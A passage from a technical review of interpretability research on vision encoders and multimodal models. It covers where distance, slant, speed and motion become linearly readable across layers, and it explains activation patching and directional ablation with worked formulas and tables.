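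### Distance in an image classifier

Sanghavi's study avoids the problem with the sign, because distances are all positive, and it doesn't average over the image. It uses ViT-B/16, a 12-block encoder that Google trained to sort images into about 21,000 classes. The encoder divides a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. Its training labels don't include distance. Sanghavi numbers the embedding as layer 0, so layer 5 is the output of the fifth block. Zhang and colleagues number their blocks from 0, so their block 5 is the sixth.

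The distances come from NYU Depth V2, a set of indoor photographs with depth measurements. A linear probe predicts the mean distance of the surfaces visible in each patch. Sanghavi trained the probes on 675 images, used 120 to decide when to stop training, and tested on 654. A second set of probes predicts whether a patch contains a boundary that most human annotators marked. Their score is average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the patches and about 0.34 for a random one on these test images. The same probes on a ViT-B/16 with random weights serve as a baseline.

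| Output of | Distance MAE, trained (m) | Distance MAE, random weights (m) | Boundaries, trained | Boundaries, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.127 | 1.195 | 0.456 | 0.392 |
| 3rd block | 1.076 | – | 0.817 | 0.597 |
| 4th block | 0.887 | 1.112 | – | – |
| 5th block | 0.875 | 1.111 | 0.833 | 0.601 |
| 6th block | 0.878 | 1.094 | 0.832 | 0.599 |
| 8th block | 0.875 | 1.122 | 0.803 | 0.599 |
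| 12th block | 0.992 | 1.091 | 0.617 | 0.593 |

The error in estimated distance levels off by the fifth block at the latest. The MAE is 0.875 m at both the fifth and eighth blocks and only 3 mm higher at the sixth. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference this small isn't meaningful. Sanghavi concludes that boundaries peak at the fifth and sixth blocks and distance at the eighth, and interprets the gap as the extra computation needed to get from local edges to the layout of a room, but these errors don't support a distance peak at the eighth block.

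Sanghavi also reports that the gap holds for MLP probes. However, those probes predict distance best at the sixth block, with an MAE of 0.920 m, and boundaries best at the sixth and seventh, so distance does not peak later than boundaries.

The way the scores rise is better evidence for the same ordering. By the third block, boundary detection has made 96% of its improvement over the embedding, while distance has made 20%. Distance reaches 95% by the fourth block. By the eighth, boundary scores have started to fall, but distance scores have not. Distance's initial rise lags by about one block, though this estimate again comes from single runs.

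At the eighth block, the error is 1.122 m with random weights and 0.875 m with trained weights, a reduction of 22%. Sanghavi reports a 23% reduction from a random-weight error of about 1.07 m, but the reduction from that figure is 18%. The untrained network probably does as well as it does because the lower part of an indoor photograph usually shows nearer surfaces. ViT-B/16 adds a position vector to each patch token, and even random position vectors let a linear probe learn a typical distance for each place in the picture. Training adds information that depends on the particular scene, but an average error of 0.875 m is still large in a room a few metres deep.

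### Why early blocks do worse and middle blocks level off

According to Sanghavi, the early blocks do poorly because cues such as perspective and relative size have to spread across the whole grid of patches. ViT-B/16 is a good test of this explanation because all its blocks use full attention. Two patches in opposite corners can exchange information in the first block, yet the distance score barely improves until the fourth, so the time information takes to travel is unlikely to explain the delay. The first blocks more likely compute the features that later blocks compare. The early rise in boundary detection is consistent with this, although the order alone doesn't show that the distance signal is built from boundaries.

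The same reasoning applies to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where tokens cannot exchange information between windows before block 7. Physical slant rises slowly in its encoder, but it also rises gradually in the CLIP and SigLIP encoders in LLaVA and PaliGemma, which have no windows. The windows may shift the curve, but they can't be the main cause of its shape.

Averaging partly explains the low early scores in the slant profile, especially at the patch embedding. But it cannot explain the low early scores in Sanghavi's profile, where each patch has its own prediction, so the early blocks are weak on at least one measure that does not depend on averaging.

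Some of what a probe can read early on may also reflect position and simple properties of the patch rather than geometry. At the embedding, the trained classifier's error of 1.127 m is close to that of the random network at later depths, which these properties could explain. A correlation of this kind may disappear in the next few blocks, and Sanghavi's interventions, which a later section covers, suggest that early signals are short-lived.

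The plateau has two possible explanations. The fourth or fifth block could write a distance signal to the residual stream that remains there through the later blocks, or each later block could partly overwrite the signal and compute it again. A probe would produce the same flat curve in either case, so distinguishing them requires an intervention such as activation patching.

### Why scores fall near the exit

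Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder's last blocks reorganise their features for the language model, which makes geometry less accessible. But Sanghavi's classifier declines too, and it has never been connected to a language model, so training with one cannot be necessary. Sanghavi attributes the decline to the final blocks specialising in telling classes apart and discarding spatial detail. This explanation would fit both cases if broadened to say that late features follow the training objective.

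In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of linear probe to each of the 24 blocks of DINOv2-L, using images from NYU Depth V2. For each patch, the probes predicted the direction its surface faces, its distance, and the category of object it belongs to. They predicted surface direction best at the 18th block, distance at the 21st and object category at the 24th.

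Linear probes' performance on object category did not decline along with their performance on distance and surface slant, so the last blocks' activations are probably not harder for linear probes to use in general. The result is consistent with a gradual shift from geometry to categories, but it is a correlation and does not show that the encoder loses distance information because it represents categories.

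Results from other encoders suggest that the same block can support both strong classification and good distance estimates. *DINOv3* (2025) analyses each block of the 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv2's successor, which has 40 blocks. Classification improves smoothly through the network, while distance estimates are best at around the 32nd block and only slightly worse at the last. Danier and colleagues' findings for the smaller DINOv2, described in the previous section, are consistent with this, since results for perspective and object size were best in its last block.

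*Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) even reports that distance becomes steadily more predictable up to the last of the 24 blocks in DINOv3-L. However, its test differs in fitting a new regression to each of 100 photographs, with all 1,024 numbers of a token as predictors of that token's distance. This measures how well features can trace the distances within one picture, not whether the same direction in activation space corresponds to distance across pictures. With so many predictors for a single image, a high R² can also reflect how varied the tokens are. The finding is therefore a weak counterexample to the late decline, weaker than the one in *DINOv3*.

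| Encoder | Quantity | Best position | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Distance | 5th to 8th of 12 | 13% higher error |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Signed slant | 18th to 20th of 32 | R² lower by 0.11 |
| DINOv2-L | Surface direction | 18th of 24 | Lower |
| DINOv2-L | Distance | 21st of 24 | Lower |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | Distance | about 32nd of 40 | Slightly lower |
| DINOv3-L | Distance within one image | 24th of 24 | Best |

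The table always numbers the first block as 1. The best position ranges from less than halfway through the encoder to its end, so "the middle" is a loose description.

Some of the decline in Qwen2.5-VL-3B may come from the method. Zhang and colleagues used a ridge penalty of 1 at every block. As the previous section explained, a fixed penalty can distort a profile when activations change in size with depth. If activations are larger in the late blocks, the penalty would constrain the probe less there, making it easier to fit noise. This is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the decline also appears for the sign, which the researchers read with a different kind of probe.

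A lower score also doesn't mean that the information is gone. Zhang and colleagues found slant somewhat easier to read after the merger than before it, although the merger's only input from the image is the output of block 31. At least some of the decline must therefore come from a change in how the information is encoded. At the last block of ViT-B/16, the trained network keeps about 40% of its advantage over the random one for distance, but only 10% for boundaries. Sanghavi's statement that both signals collapse at the final layer is therefore accurate only for boundaries.

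How much the decline matters depends on which encoder layer supplies a multimodal model's features. According to *Seeing Before Answering* (2026), models of the LLaVA family usually take them from the vision encoder's penultimate layer, so a loss in the last block doesn't affect the language model. LLaVA-1.5 also kept its CLIP encoder frozen while the rest of the model was trained, so any loss of geometry in the encoder's late layers comes from CLIP's own training.

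The steepest fall in Zhang and colleagues' data is in Chameleon. The R² for physical slant is above 0.9 from layer 12 to layer 30, then drops to 0.065 at layer 31, the last. There, the R² for optical slant also falls to 0.033 and accuracy on the sign to 0.552. The researchers take this as a sign that the model discards geometry in the step that generates language. But Chameleon's last layer, unlike a vision encoder's, produces the output used to predict the next token at each position. When the model writes an answer, the text tokens attend to the image tokens inside each layer, where they can use the slant information computed in layers 12 to 30. The last layer's output at the image positions does not feed into the answer.

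### What an encoder's training changes

Most of these encoders differ in size, data and training method at once, so their profiles can't show which of the three matters. Zhou and colleagues held the design constant by comparing three versions of ViT-Large. DINOv2 learns by matching the outputs of two copies of the network on different views of an image. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns by reconstructing hidden patches pixel by pixel. iBOT learns by both matching outputs and predicting hidden patches.

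Three kinds of probe predicted distance from the joined features of the 6th, 12th, 18th and 24th blocks. The linear probe and the MLP treat each patch separately, while the DPT decoder also combines information from different patches. The score is the share of predicted distances within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| Encoder | Linear | MLP | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 91.6% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
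| iBOT-L | 82.0% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| MAE-L | 60.3% | 63.9% | 70.2% |

MAE gains almost ten points from the strongest probe, while DINOv2 gains about three. Zhou and colleagues infer that MAE spreads information about distance over several patches, whereas DINOv2 encodes it within each patch in a form a linear probe can use. Even with DPT, MAE stays more than 20 points below DINOv2's linear score, so this difference in encoding doesn't explain the gap alone. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because DINOv2 was trained on a much larger set of images.

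A masked autoencoder (MAE) does far better on slant from texture. Zhang and colleagues also probed an MAE encoder with 86 million parameters on its own, and obtained an R² of 0.856 for signed physical slant and 0.997 for optical slant. These scores are close to those of the best blocks of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, although the MAE was trained without any text. The contrast may arise because the dotted surfaces contain only texture, which an encoder must represent in detail to reconstruct pixels. Distances in a furnished room depend more on recognising objects and layout. An encoder's rank on one geometric task is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another.

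Zhou and colleagues also looked at how many directions in activation space the linear probe needs. Their probe sorts distances into 256 bins, so its weights form a matrix instead of a single vector. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find a matrix's most important directions, to keep only the part of each activation that lies along the strongest k directions. They then applied the original probe without retraining it.

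With features from all four blocks, MAE reached 98% of its full linear score with 32 directions, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. The same number of random directions scored below 18%. Within single blocks of DINOv2, eight directions were nearly enough up to the 11th block, but not from about the 12th onwards. This suggests that the middle blocks hold more detailed information about distance than the early ones, spread over more directions.

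The models also differ in how much of the probe's weight falls on each of the four blocks. For DINOv2, the 12th and 18th blocks together receive 72.5% and the 24th only 10.3%. The weight is spread more evenly for MAE and iBOT, with 19.4% and 22.3% on the last block. These shares are less direct evidence than the scores for single blocks, because a probe needs smaller weights for larger activations. Unless the features have the same scale, a low share can partly reflect the size of a block's vectors.

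The cleanest way to test the effect of training is to compare an encoder with a version of it trained further on distance. Depth Anything V2-L is such a version of DINOv2-L. Linear probes on each encoder's averaged output can estimate the number of cubes in rendered objects made of 10 to 15 cubes, some of which may be partly hidden. The rank correlation with the true number is 0.53 for DINOv2-L and 0.65 for Depth Anything V2-L. For the number of visible floors, the two are almost equal, at 0.92 and 0.93. Training on distance seems to help with volume, but these figures come from 100 objects, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

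Encoders trained with language can evidently represent volume too. SigLIP 2, which learned mainly from images and text, reaches 0.70 for the number of cubes, and the encoders inside the multimodal models Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B reach 0.62 and 0.66. CLIP, an older encoder of the same general kind as SigLIP 2, reaches only 0.44.

These scores come from the end of the encoder, where the profiles for slant and distance have usually begun to fall, but a stronger probe can recover much more information there. On the same kind of objects, a ridge probe on averaged features from the Qwen3.5-27B encoder gives the exact number of cubes of every colour for 21% of objects. A probe that learns how to weight the patch tokens does so for 62%. When this second probe is trained on 200 objects instead of 800, its score drops to 15%, so a low score at the end of the encoder can reflect too little training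 data as easily as a loss of information.

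## Speed and motion across the encoder's blocks

An encoder can estimate distance from a single photograph, but it has to compare at least two frames to measure speed. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) illustrates this with pairs of simulated states that have identical positions and opposite velocities. A single frame looks the same for both states, so any vector computed from it alone is the same too.

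Even with two frames, a model needs the distance to work out the speed, as the first section noted. Suppose a car drives at 36 km/h towards a parked van 20 m away. Half a second later, the car is 5 m closer, and the van looks 20/15, or 1.33, times as large. A car at 18 km/h that starts 10 m away gets 2.5 m closer in the same time, and the van again looks 10/7.5, or 1.33, times as large.

An encoder can compare frames only if it connects them. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder connects frames only in pairs. LLaVA-Video's encoder processes each frame separately, so the language model has to do all the comparing. In video encoders such as V-JEPA 2, attention connects all the frames of a clip.

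### Three speed tasks from city driving

Winter and colleagues tested three speeds on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives: the current speed of another vehicle marked with a green box, the current speed of the car carrying the camera, and that same car's speed three seconds later. The models received either one frame or five frames taken half a second apart. In most tests they chose between stopped (below 1.8 km/h), slow (up to 18 km/h) and moderate (anything faster). The score is macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the three classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Random guesses that follow the class frequencies score 33.3%.

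The researchers probed six models: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason1 and Cosmos-Reason2 (physical-reasoning variants of the two Qwen models), InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-Video. At each encoder block they averaged the patch tokens, and at each language-model layer they took the last token of the prompt. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each vector to the 128 directions along which the training activations vary most, then fitted linear probes. They trained the probes on 6,000 samples from 547 scenes and tested them on samples from 150 other scenes.

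PCA limits overfitting, but it keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not they relate to speed. If buildings, weather and road layout cause most of the variation at a block, the 128 directions may leave out a weaker speed signal that a probe on the full vector would detect.

### The car's own speed and the speed of others

The table gives macro-F1 in per cent for the last layer of each language model and for the models' answers. All columns except the first are for five frames.

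| Model | Own speed, probe (one frame) | Own speed, probe | Own speed, answer | Other vehicle, probe | Other vehicle, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1 | 59.6 | 82.3 | 33.1 | 49.7 | 42.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5 | 77.4 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 61.3 | 77.3 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 30.5 |
| LLaVA-Video | 55.8 | 74.1 | 25.3 | 42.5 | 14.2 |
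| InternVL2.5 | 57.7 | 75.9 | 23.4 | 33.4 | 40.4 |

Probes read the car's own speed well above chance from a single frame, and four more frames add 13 to 23 points, but the models' own answers stay close to chance. The errors from the first section, for Cosmos-Reason1, InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL, show the same gap (4.7 to 5.8 km/h for probes, 10.2 to 16.8 km/h for answers). Always answering the median speed, 20.2 km/h, would give an MAE of 10.5 km/h, so even the best answers are only slightly more accurate than a constant guess. These probes read the end of the language model, so we can't tell from their errors how much of the speed the encoder had already computed.

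The other vehicle's speed is hard to recover even with a probe. The models do not seem to lose track of the vehicle, because marking it in all five frames changed their average answer score by only −0.6 points. Unexpectedly, probes for the other vehicle's speed had a higher median score across the six models when the prompt asked about the car's own speed (52.5%) than when it asked about the other vehicle (39.2%). Winter and colleagues infer that the models organise motion around the camera's own movement. Another possible explanation is that vehicles in the same traffic tend to move at similar speeds, so a probe could estimate one speed from the other.

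Results for the future speed are harder to interpret. The probes' MAE is 7.0 to 8.3 km/h, whereas using the true current speed as the prediction gives 4.1 km/h. A probe could therefore reach its score by decoding only the current speed, even if the activations contain no forecast.

The researchers also included the car's current speed in the prompt. When the value was correct, Qwen3-VL's score for the car's speed rose from 40.9% to 82.0%. When the value came from an incorrect speed class, the median score across the six models fell to 11%, far below chance. The models can report a speed from the text, but they do not reliably check it against the video.

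### Where in the model speed becomes readable

In the Qwen and Cosmos models, a probe can already recover much of the car's own speed from the encoder's output. In InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-Video, the probe's score rises more within the language model. The score often peaks before the last layer.

Winter and colleagues point out that the type of encoder cannot explain this difference, since Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-Video both use encoders from the SigLIP family. They suggest the projector, the language model, preprocessing or training as possible reasons. The treatment of frames is a simpler candidate. If an encoder processes frames separately and the researcher averages the tokens of all five, a linear probe computes

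w · (1/5) Σ g(t) + b = (1/5) Σ [w · g(t) + b]

where g(t) is the average token of frame t. The right-hand side is the mean of five single-frame guesses. It contains no comparison between frames, however precisely the encoder represents the position of every object. The Qwen encoders mix two frames before the first block, so even their averaged tokens can reflect movement. The low encoder scores of LLaVA-Video and InternVL2.5 may therefore say more about averaging than about the encoders.

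*Mind the Temporal Gap* (2026) trained a one-layer convolutional network on the encoder output of VideoLLaMA2, keeping the eight frames separate, with 576 tokens each. The network distinguished acceleration from braking in 86.25% of cases. The encoder's output evidently contains the positions needed to detect a change of speed, though the network may have compared them across frames itself.

### What shuffling the frames shows

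Winter and colleagues also shuffled the four earlier frames while keeping the current one in place. This made little difference to the answers for most models and tasks. On the own-speed task, the probe's score for Qwen3-VL fell from 77.3% to 76.5%, and the score for the model's answers fell from 40.9% to 40.1%. The researchers describe the models as using the video like a bag of frames.

The models may still use motion. If a car drives at a steady 36 km/h, its camera takes the five pictures at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 m along the road, and they span 20 m in any order. A stationary car's pictures are almost identical. A model can therefore estimate a steady speed from how much the frames differ, without knowing their order. It needs the order to distinguish acceleration from braking or driving forwards from reversing, but neither distinction matters much for the three speed classes.

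The gain from extra frames doesn't prove that the model processes motion either, because five frames also give it five chances to spot a red traffic light or an empty road. Doubling the time between frames would be a better test, since a model that measures displacement should then predict about twice the speed.

### Training the encoder, the language model or both

To test whether training could close the gap, Winter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL and Alpamayo-1.5, which was already specialised for driving. They used QLoRA, which freezes a compressed copy of the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. For the vehicle's own speed, they compared adding these matrices to the encoder, the language model or both.

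| Part trained | Qwen3-VL, probe | Qwen3-VL, answer | Alpamayo-1.5, probe | Alpamayo-1.5, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 40.9 | 74.4 | 44.3 |
| Encoder only | 85.9 | 87.6 | 67.4 | 47.5 |
| Language model only | 87.5 | 89.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| Both | 89.0 | 90.1 | 83.0 | 79.4 |

When only the language model was trained, Qwen3-VL's answers reached 89.0%, so the original encoder output already contained nearly all the information about these classes that full training could use. Training only the encoder worked almost as well, so an unchanged language model can evidently name the right class if the encoder supplies the information in a suitable form.

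Alpamayo-1.5 gained little from training the encoder alone. The researchers trained it with smaller batches and did not tune the settings for either model, so the difference in the two models' results may not reflect a difference between their encoders. Alpamayo-1.5's earlier training also included data derived from nuScenes.

Training Qwen3-VL to answer in km/h reduced its mean absolute error for own speed from 10.4 to 2.9 km/h, which matches a probe on the same model (3.0 km/h). For the other vehicle's speed, the error fell only from 15.5 to 8.8 km/h, while always guessing the same speed gives an error of 11.7 km/h. Fine-tuning also made frame order somewhat more important. Shuffling the frames lowered the three-class model's answer score for own speed by 0.8 points before fine-tuning and 3.1 points after.

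### The physics emergence zone in V-JEPA 2

Videos of city traffic mix speed with many other cues. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used simpler videos to study encoders trained without text, mainly three sizes of V-JEPA 2. They first trained probes on IntPhys, which pairs physically possible clips with impossible ones, for example clips where an object vanishes or changes shape. The two clips in each pair are identical until a certain frame.

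In all three sizes, accuracy jumps from the chance level of about 50% to 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the encoder. Joseph and colleagues call this the Physics Emergence Zone. In the 24-block version, it lies around layer 8 (the ninth block, since they count from 0). The largest VideoMAE-v2 shows a similar transition, but the smaller versions do not show it reliably.

A probe that detects shuffled frames shows the same jump, but probes for counting objects, classifying photographs and recognising actions in everyday videos do not. The zone is therefore not a general effect of depth. Its name may be too specific, though, because impossible clips and shuffled clips both break continuity over time, and the encoder may encode that break without representing a physical law.

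Attention between nearby patches seems to matter here. Joseph and colleagues blocked this attention in the zone's layers and measured what probes could still decode. Each time step is a pair of frames.

| Attention blocked | Motion direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Photograph classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
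| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Because this is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than the profiles are that the zone's local attention contributes to both abilities. Photograph classification hardly changes in the last row, so general damage to the encoder is unlikely to explain the loss of direction.

Accuracy on IntPhys peaks in the middle third and declines towards the output. Other physical tests do not always show this decline. On MVP, the benchmark of plausible and implausible clips described earlier, Punzo and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 scored best at the last of the four depths they tested, with all three types of probe. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reproduced the zone in V-JEPA but found the strongest signal in three video generators at intermediate to late depth (blocks 17 to 22). The depth at which one signal appears in V-JEPA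 2, a third of the way up, is therefore a poor guide to where physical information is strongest in video models generally.

### How the encoder represents velocity

To separate speed from direction, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, with eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 m/s and seven starting positions. Speed is readable from the earliest layers, but direction becomes reliably readable only at the zone.

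A fixed overhead camera filmed every clip, so a given pixel shift between frames always corresponds to the same speed. The probe doesn't need to correct for distance, unlike one that estimates a car's speed from the road. It can use the ball's shift in pixels, which the first layers can compute locally.

The early layers encode direction too, but in fragments tied to particular places in the picture. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-block version, probes on single patches suddenly become able to read direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame begins to work on the other half. The zone is therefore where the same code for direction begins to apply across the picture.

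The evidence on acceleration is weaker. Joseph and colleagues found acceleration readable as early in the encoder as velocity and concluded that the encoder need not compute velocity first. But every ball in their acceleration clips starts from rest, so a ball accelerating at 2 m/s² travels 0.44 m in the clip's 0.67 seconds and one at 10 m/s² travels 2.2 m. A probe can predict the acceleration from the distance covered or the average speed, so its success does not show that the encoder represents acceleration separately.

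They also found that the directions in activation space that probes use for motion direction and for plausibility overlap no more than random directions do. They take this to rule out a shared variable. But whether a path is plausible depends on how its direction of motion changes, and a later nonlinear step could compute that from the motion code and store the result along a different axis.

### Removing and steering directions

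How many directions in activation space does a quantity occupy? Joseph and colleagues estimated this by removing them one after another. They trained a linear probe, deleted the part of every activation vector that the probe used, and trained a new probe on the remainder:

X ← X − XQQᵀ

The rows of X are the activations, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's weights. They repeated the step until the probe performed close to chance. This took about 40 to 50 features for motion direction at the zone and up to 80 near the output, compared with about 20 for plausibility.

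Such counts measure redundancy as well as dimension. Suppose two activations both equal the ball's speed plus noise, and the second is much noisier. The first probe relies almost entirely on the first activation. After the procedure removes that probe's direction, a new probe can still read speed from the second activation. The procedure therefore counts two directions, although changes in speed move the two activations together along a single diagonal.

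Steering gives independent evidence that one direction in activation space is not enough. At layer 8, the researchers altered activations so that every ball would appear to roll at 90°, then measured the result with a separate probe trained on other clips. The average error relative to 90° was 82.9° before the change, stayed above 50° when they steered with one to five probes, and fell to 11.9° with 20. Because the separate probe read the same layer they had changed, the experiment does not show whether later blocks preserve the new direction of motion.

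In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to steer plausibility with a single vector. Alam used VideoMAE-base, which has 12 blocks, and 360 IntPhys clips, split into 216 for training, 72 for validation and 72 for testing. A concept activation vector v is a probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Alam added αv to every token at layer 5, the sixth block. The probe then classified every test clip as impossible with α = 5 and as possible with α = −5.

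At layer 5 itself, this outcome follows from the arithmetic. Adding αv to the activations x changes the probe's output to

w · (x + αv) + b = w · x + b + α‖w‖

so a large enough α always wins. Adding the vector at layers 0 to 4 is a real test, because the change has to survive the blocks in between. It still flipped the verdict on all the clips the probe had judged possible, a quarter of the test set. Without a comparison with random vectors of the same length, it is unclear whether this effect is specific to plausibility.

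Alam found that steering at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and concluded that the steering effect is localised to layer 5 and earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, so steering at later layers could not have affected it. The results by layer don't show a clear zone either. Accuracy is 70.1% at layer 5 and 69.8% at layer 0, where the standard deviation is 3.5 points.

Accuracy fell close to chance after two or three rounds of removing directions, far fewer than in V-JEPA 2. This may be due as much to a weak probe as to a compact representation, since the first probe was only 20 points above chance and was trained on few clips.

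### What carries over to multimodal encoders

Unlike most encoders in multimodal models, V-JEPA 2 connects all frames of a clip and was trained without text. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined both differences in *Tracing the Arrow of Time* by training attentive probes to tell whether a clip runs forwards or backwards. The larger of two versions of V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, scored 88.8%, close to the human score of 89.2%. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder scored 50.7% and DINOv2 scored 50.0%.

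DINOv2's score follows from the set-up. The model processes frames one at a time, and the probe, as Han and colleagues define it, has no information about which frame a token came from. A clip and its reversal therefore produce the same set of tokens and the same probe output. Qwen2.5-VL's score is more informative. Reversing a clip swaps the two frames within each pair, which changes the tokens, but the probe could not use the difference.

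Studies of camera movement also found weak signals in this encoder. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe to distinguish zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right. The probe was right in 39.3% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The paper attributes this low accuracy to the lack of a mechanism to combine movement across the whole frame, but the encoder's four full-attention blocks can do that within each pair of frames. In *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026), a small transformer probe did best at a shallow intermediate block and worse at later ones.

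These results are compatible with own speed being readable at the output of the Qwen encoders. Speed requires only the amount of movement, whereas camera movement and the arrow of time depend on its direction or order. Speed also becomes readable before direction in V-JEPA 2, so the same order may hold in Qwen's encoders. There is no comparable evidence of a sharp transition a third of the way up Qwen's encoder, which would have to form one from pairs of frames.

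High scores for direction also need careful interpretation, because a probe can evidently infer direction from the object's positions without any motion signal in the encoder. In *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), a linear probe on the encoder output of a video-language model identified one of four directions with 99.8% accuracy. But *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports 97.4% for motion direction from SigLIP, which encodes each frame separately, and 98.8% from V-JEPA. V-JEPA's advantage over SigLIP was larger for speed (81.2% against 73.5%) and for the direction of time (80.8% against 65.3%).

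Training with text can change the late layers of an encoder that does connect frames. Han and colleagues compared InternVideo2, a video encoder, before and after training that matched its outputs to text. In both versions, accuracy at judging the direction of time is close to chance in the first layer and improves rapidly from the fifth. In the version trained with text, accuracy drops after the 25th layer and ends at 49.5%, while the version without it ends at 81.1%. The text-trained encoder's features still contained the information, since language models fine-tuned on them, with a projector that kept the frames separate, judged the direction correctly in 79.3% and 82.6% of cases.

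## How activation patching tests for transfer

Probes alone cannot show whether the plateau in Sanghavi's distance profile comes from one lasting signal or from one that each block recomputes. Activation patching can help distinguish these cases because it changes the activations at one block and measures the effect on later blocks.

### The procedure

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method for language models, where a researcher compares two prompts that differ in one key fact. The method has seven steps when applied to a van's distance in a vision encoder.

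1. Choose a recipient image with a van at 10 m and a donor image with the same van at 30 m, keeping the street, the light and the camera the same.
2. Run the donor image through the encoder and store its tokens after every block.
3. Run the recipient image without changes and record what the probes predict and what the model answers.
4. Run the recipient image again, stop after one block, and overwrite some of its activations with the donor's.
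5. Let the remaining blocks run as usual.
6. Compare the predictions or the answer with those from the two unaltered runs.
7. Repeat this for other blocks and for many pairs of images.

Patching can only reveal activations that differ between the two images. If both show the same van, patching won't reveal the activations that identify it as a van, even if the encoder needs them to judge its distance. If the donor image is also darker, a positive result may come from the difference in brightness rather than distance.

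### Three ways to change the activations

Let r be the recipient's vector for one token after the chosen block, d the donor's vector at the same position, and x′ the vector that the next block receives. A whole-state patch replaces the full vector for a chosen set of tokens S:

x′ = d for tokens in S, and x′ = r for all others

A whole-state patch in an encoder is informative only if S leaves some of the recipient's tokens in place. If S contains every token, the remaining blocks repeat the donor's run exactly, because the residual stream is their only input, and every later probe predicts the donor's distance. This is a useful test of the software, but the same would happen with any other property, such as the van's colour.

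A directional swap changes less. It takes the weight vector w of a distance probe, scales it to length 1, and exchanges only the component along that direction:

u = w / ‖w‖
x′ = r − (r · u)u + (d · u)u

The swap leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged in the recipient. Sanghavi applied it to the 20 pairs of indoor photographs with the largest contrast in depth. These pairs differ in much more than distance, but the swap copies only one number per token.

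Projection, also known as directional ablation, removes the component and needs no donor:

x′ = r − (r · u)u

The effect of the projection has to be measured with something other than the probe that supplied u, because that probe now predicts w · x′ + b = b for every patch in every image. Sanghavi reports that projection raised the error from 0.875 to 2.291 m after the fifth block but only from 0.878 to 1.305 m after the sixth, and suggests that the sixth block spreads depth over more directions. If the probes had the linear form that Sanghavi describes, each predicted a constant after projection, and the two errors differ because the probes had different constants.

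Removing random directions hardly changed the error at these blocks, which Sanghavi takes as evidence that the result isn't circular. But a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, so even a probe fitted to noise would show the same contrast. Fitting a new probe after the removal, as Joseph and colleagues did for motion, or measuring the effect at a later block is more informative. Setting the component to its average over many images, instead of to zero, also keeps the altered vectors closer to normal ones.

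### Persistence and normalised transfer

Suppose a researcher patches block L and reads the distance ŷ with a separate probe at a later block T. Persistence is the share of the change at block L that the later probe still detects:

persistence = [ŷ_T(patched) − ŷ_T(recipient)] / [ŷ_L(patched) − ŷ_L(recipient)]

Normalised transfer compares the same change with the full difference between the two images at block T:

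transfer = [ŷ_T(patched) − ŷ_T(recipient)] / [ŷ_T(donor) − ŷ_T(recipient)]

A transfer of 0 means the patch had no effect at block T, and 1 means the probe predicts the donor's distance. The table uses invented numbers for the van. The researcher patches block 12, and the probes read the average of the van's tokens.

| Run | Probe at block 12 (m) | Probe at block 16 (m) | Persistence | Transfer |
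|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, unaltered | 11 | 10 | – | 0 |
| Donor, unaltered | 29 | 30 | – | 1 |
| Swap along the probe direction | 29 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Random direction, change of equal size | 11 | 10.4 | – | 0.02 |
| Van's tokens copied from the donor | 29 | 24 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Van's tokens copied from another image with a van at 10 m | 11 | 13 | – | 0.15 |

After the swap, the probe at block 12 must predict 29 m, because the swap inserts the component that the probe reads. Sanghavi's results likewise have a value of 1 wherever the patched and measured blocks are the same. At block 16, the prediction moves by 9 m, compared with the original 18 m, so the persistence is 9/18, or 0.50. The predictions for the two images differ by 20 m at that block, so the transfer is 9/20, or 0.45.

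Both ratios become unstable when the denominator is small, so the images should differ clearly in distance. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of normalised transfer based on the probability of the donor's answer. It keeps only pairs where the model answers correctly for both images, and limits every score to the range from 0 to 1. The limit prevents extreme values, but it also hides patches that make the donor's answer less likely. If a patch has no effect and noise moves the scores above and below zero equally often, raising the negative scores to 0 makes the average positive.

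### Matching positions and choosing tokens

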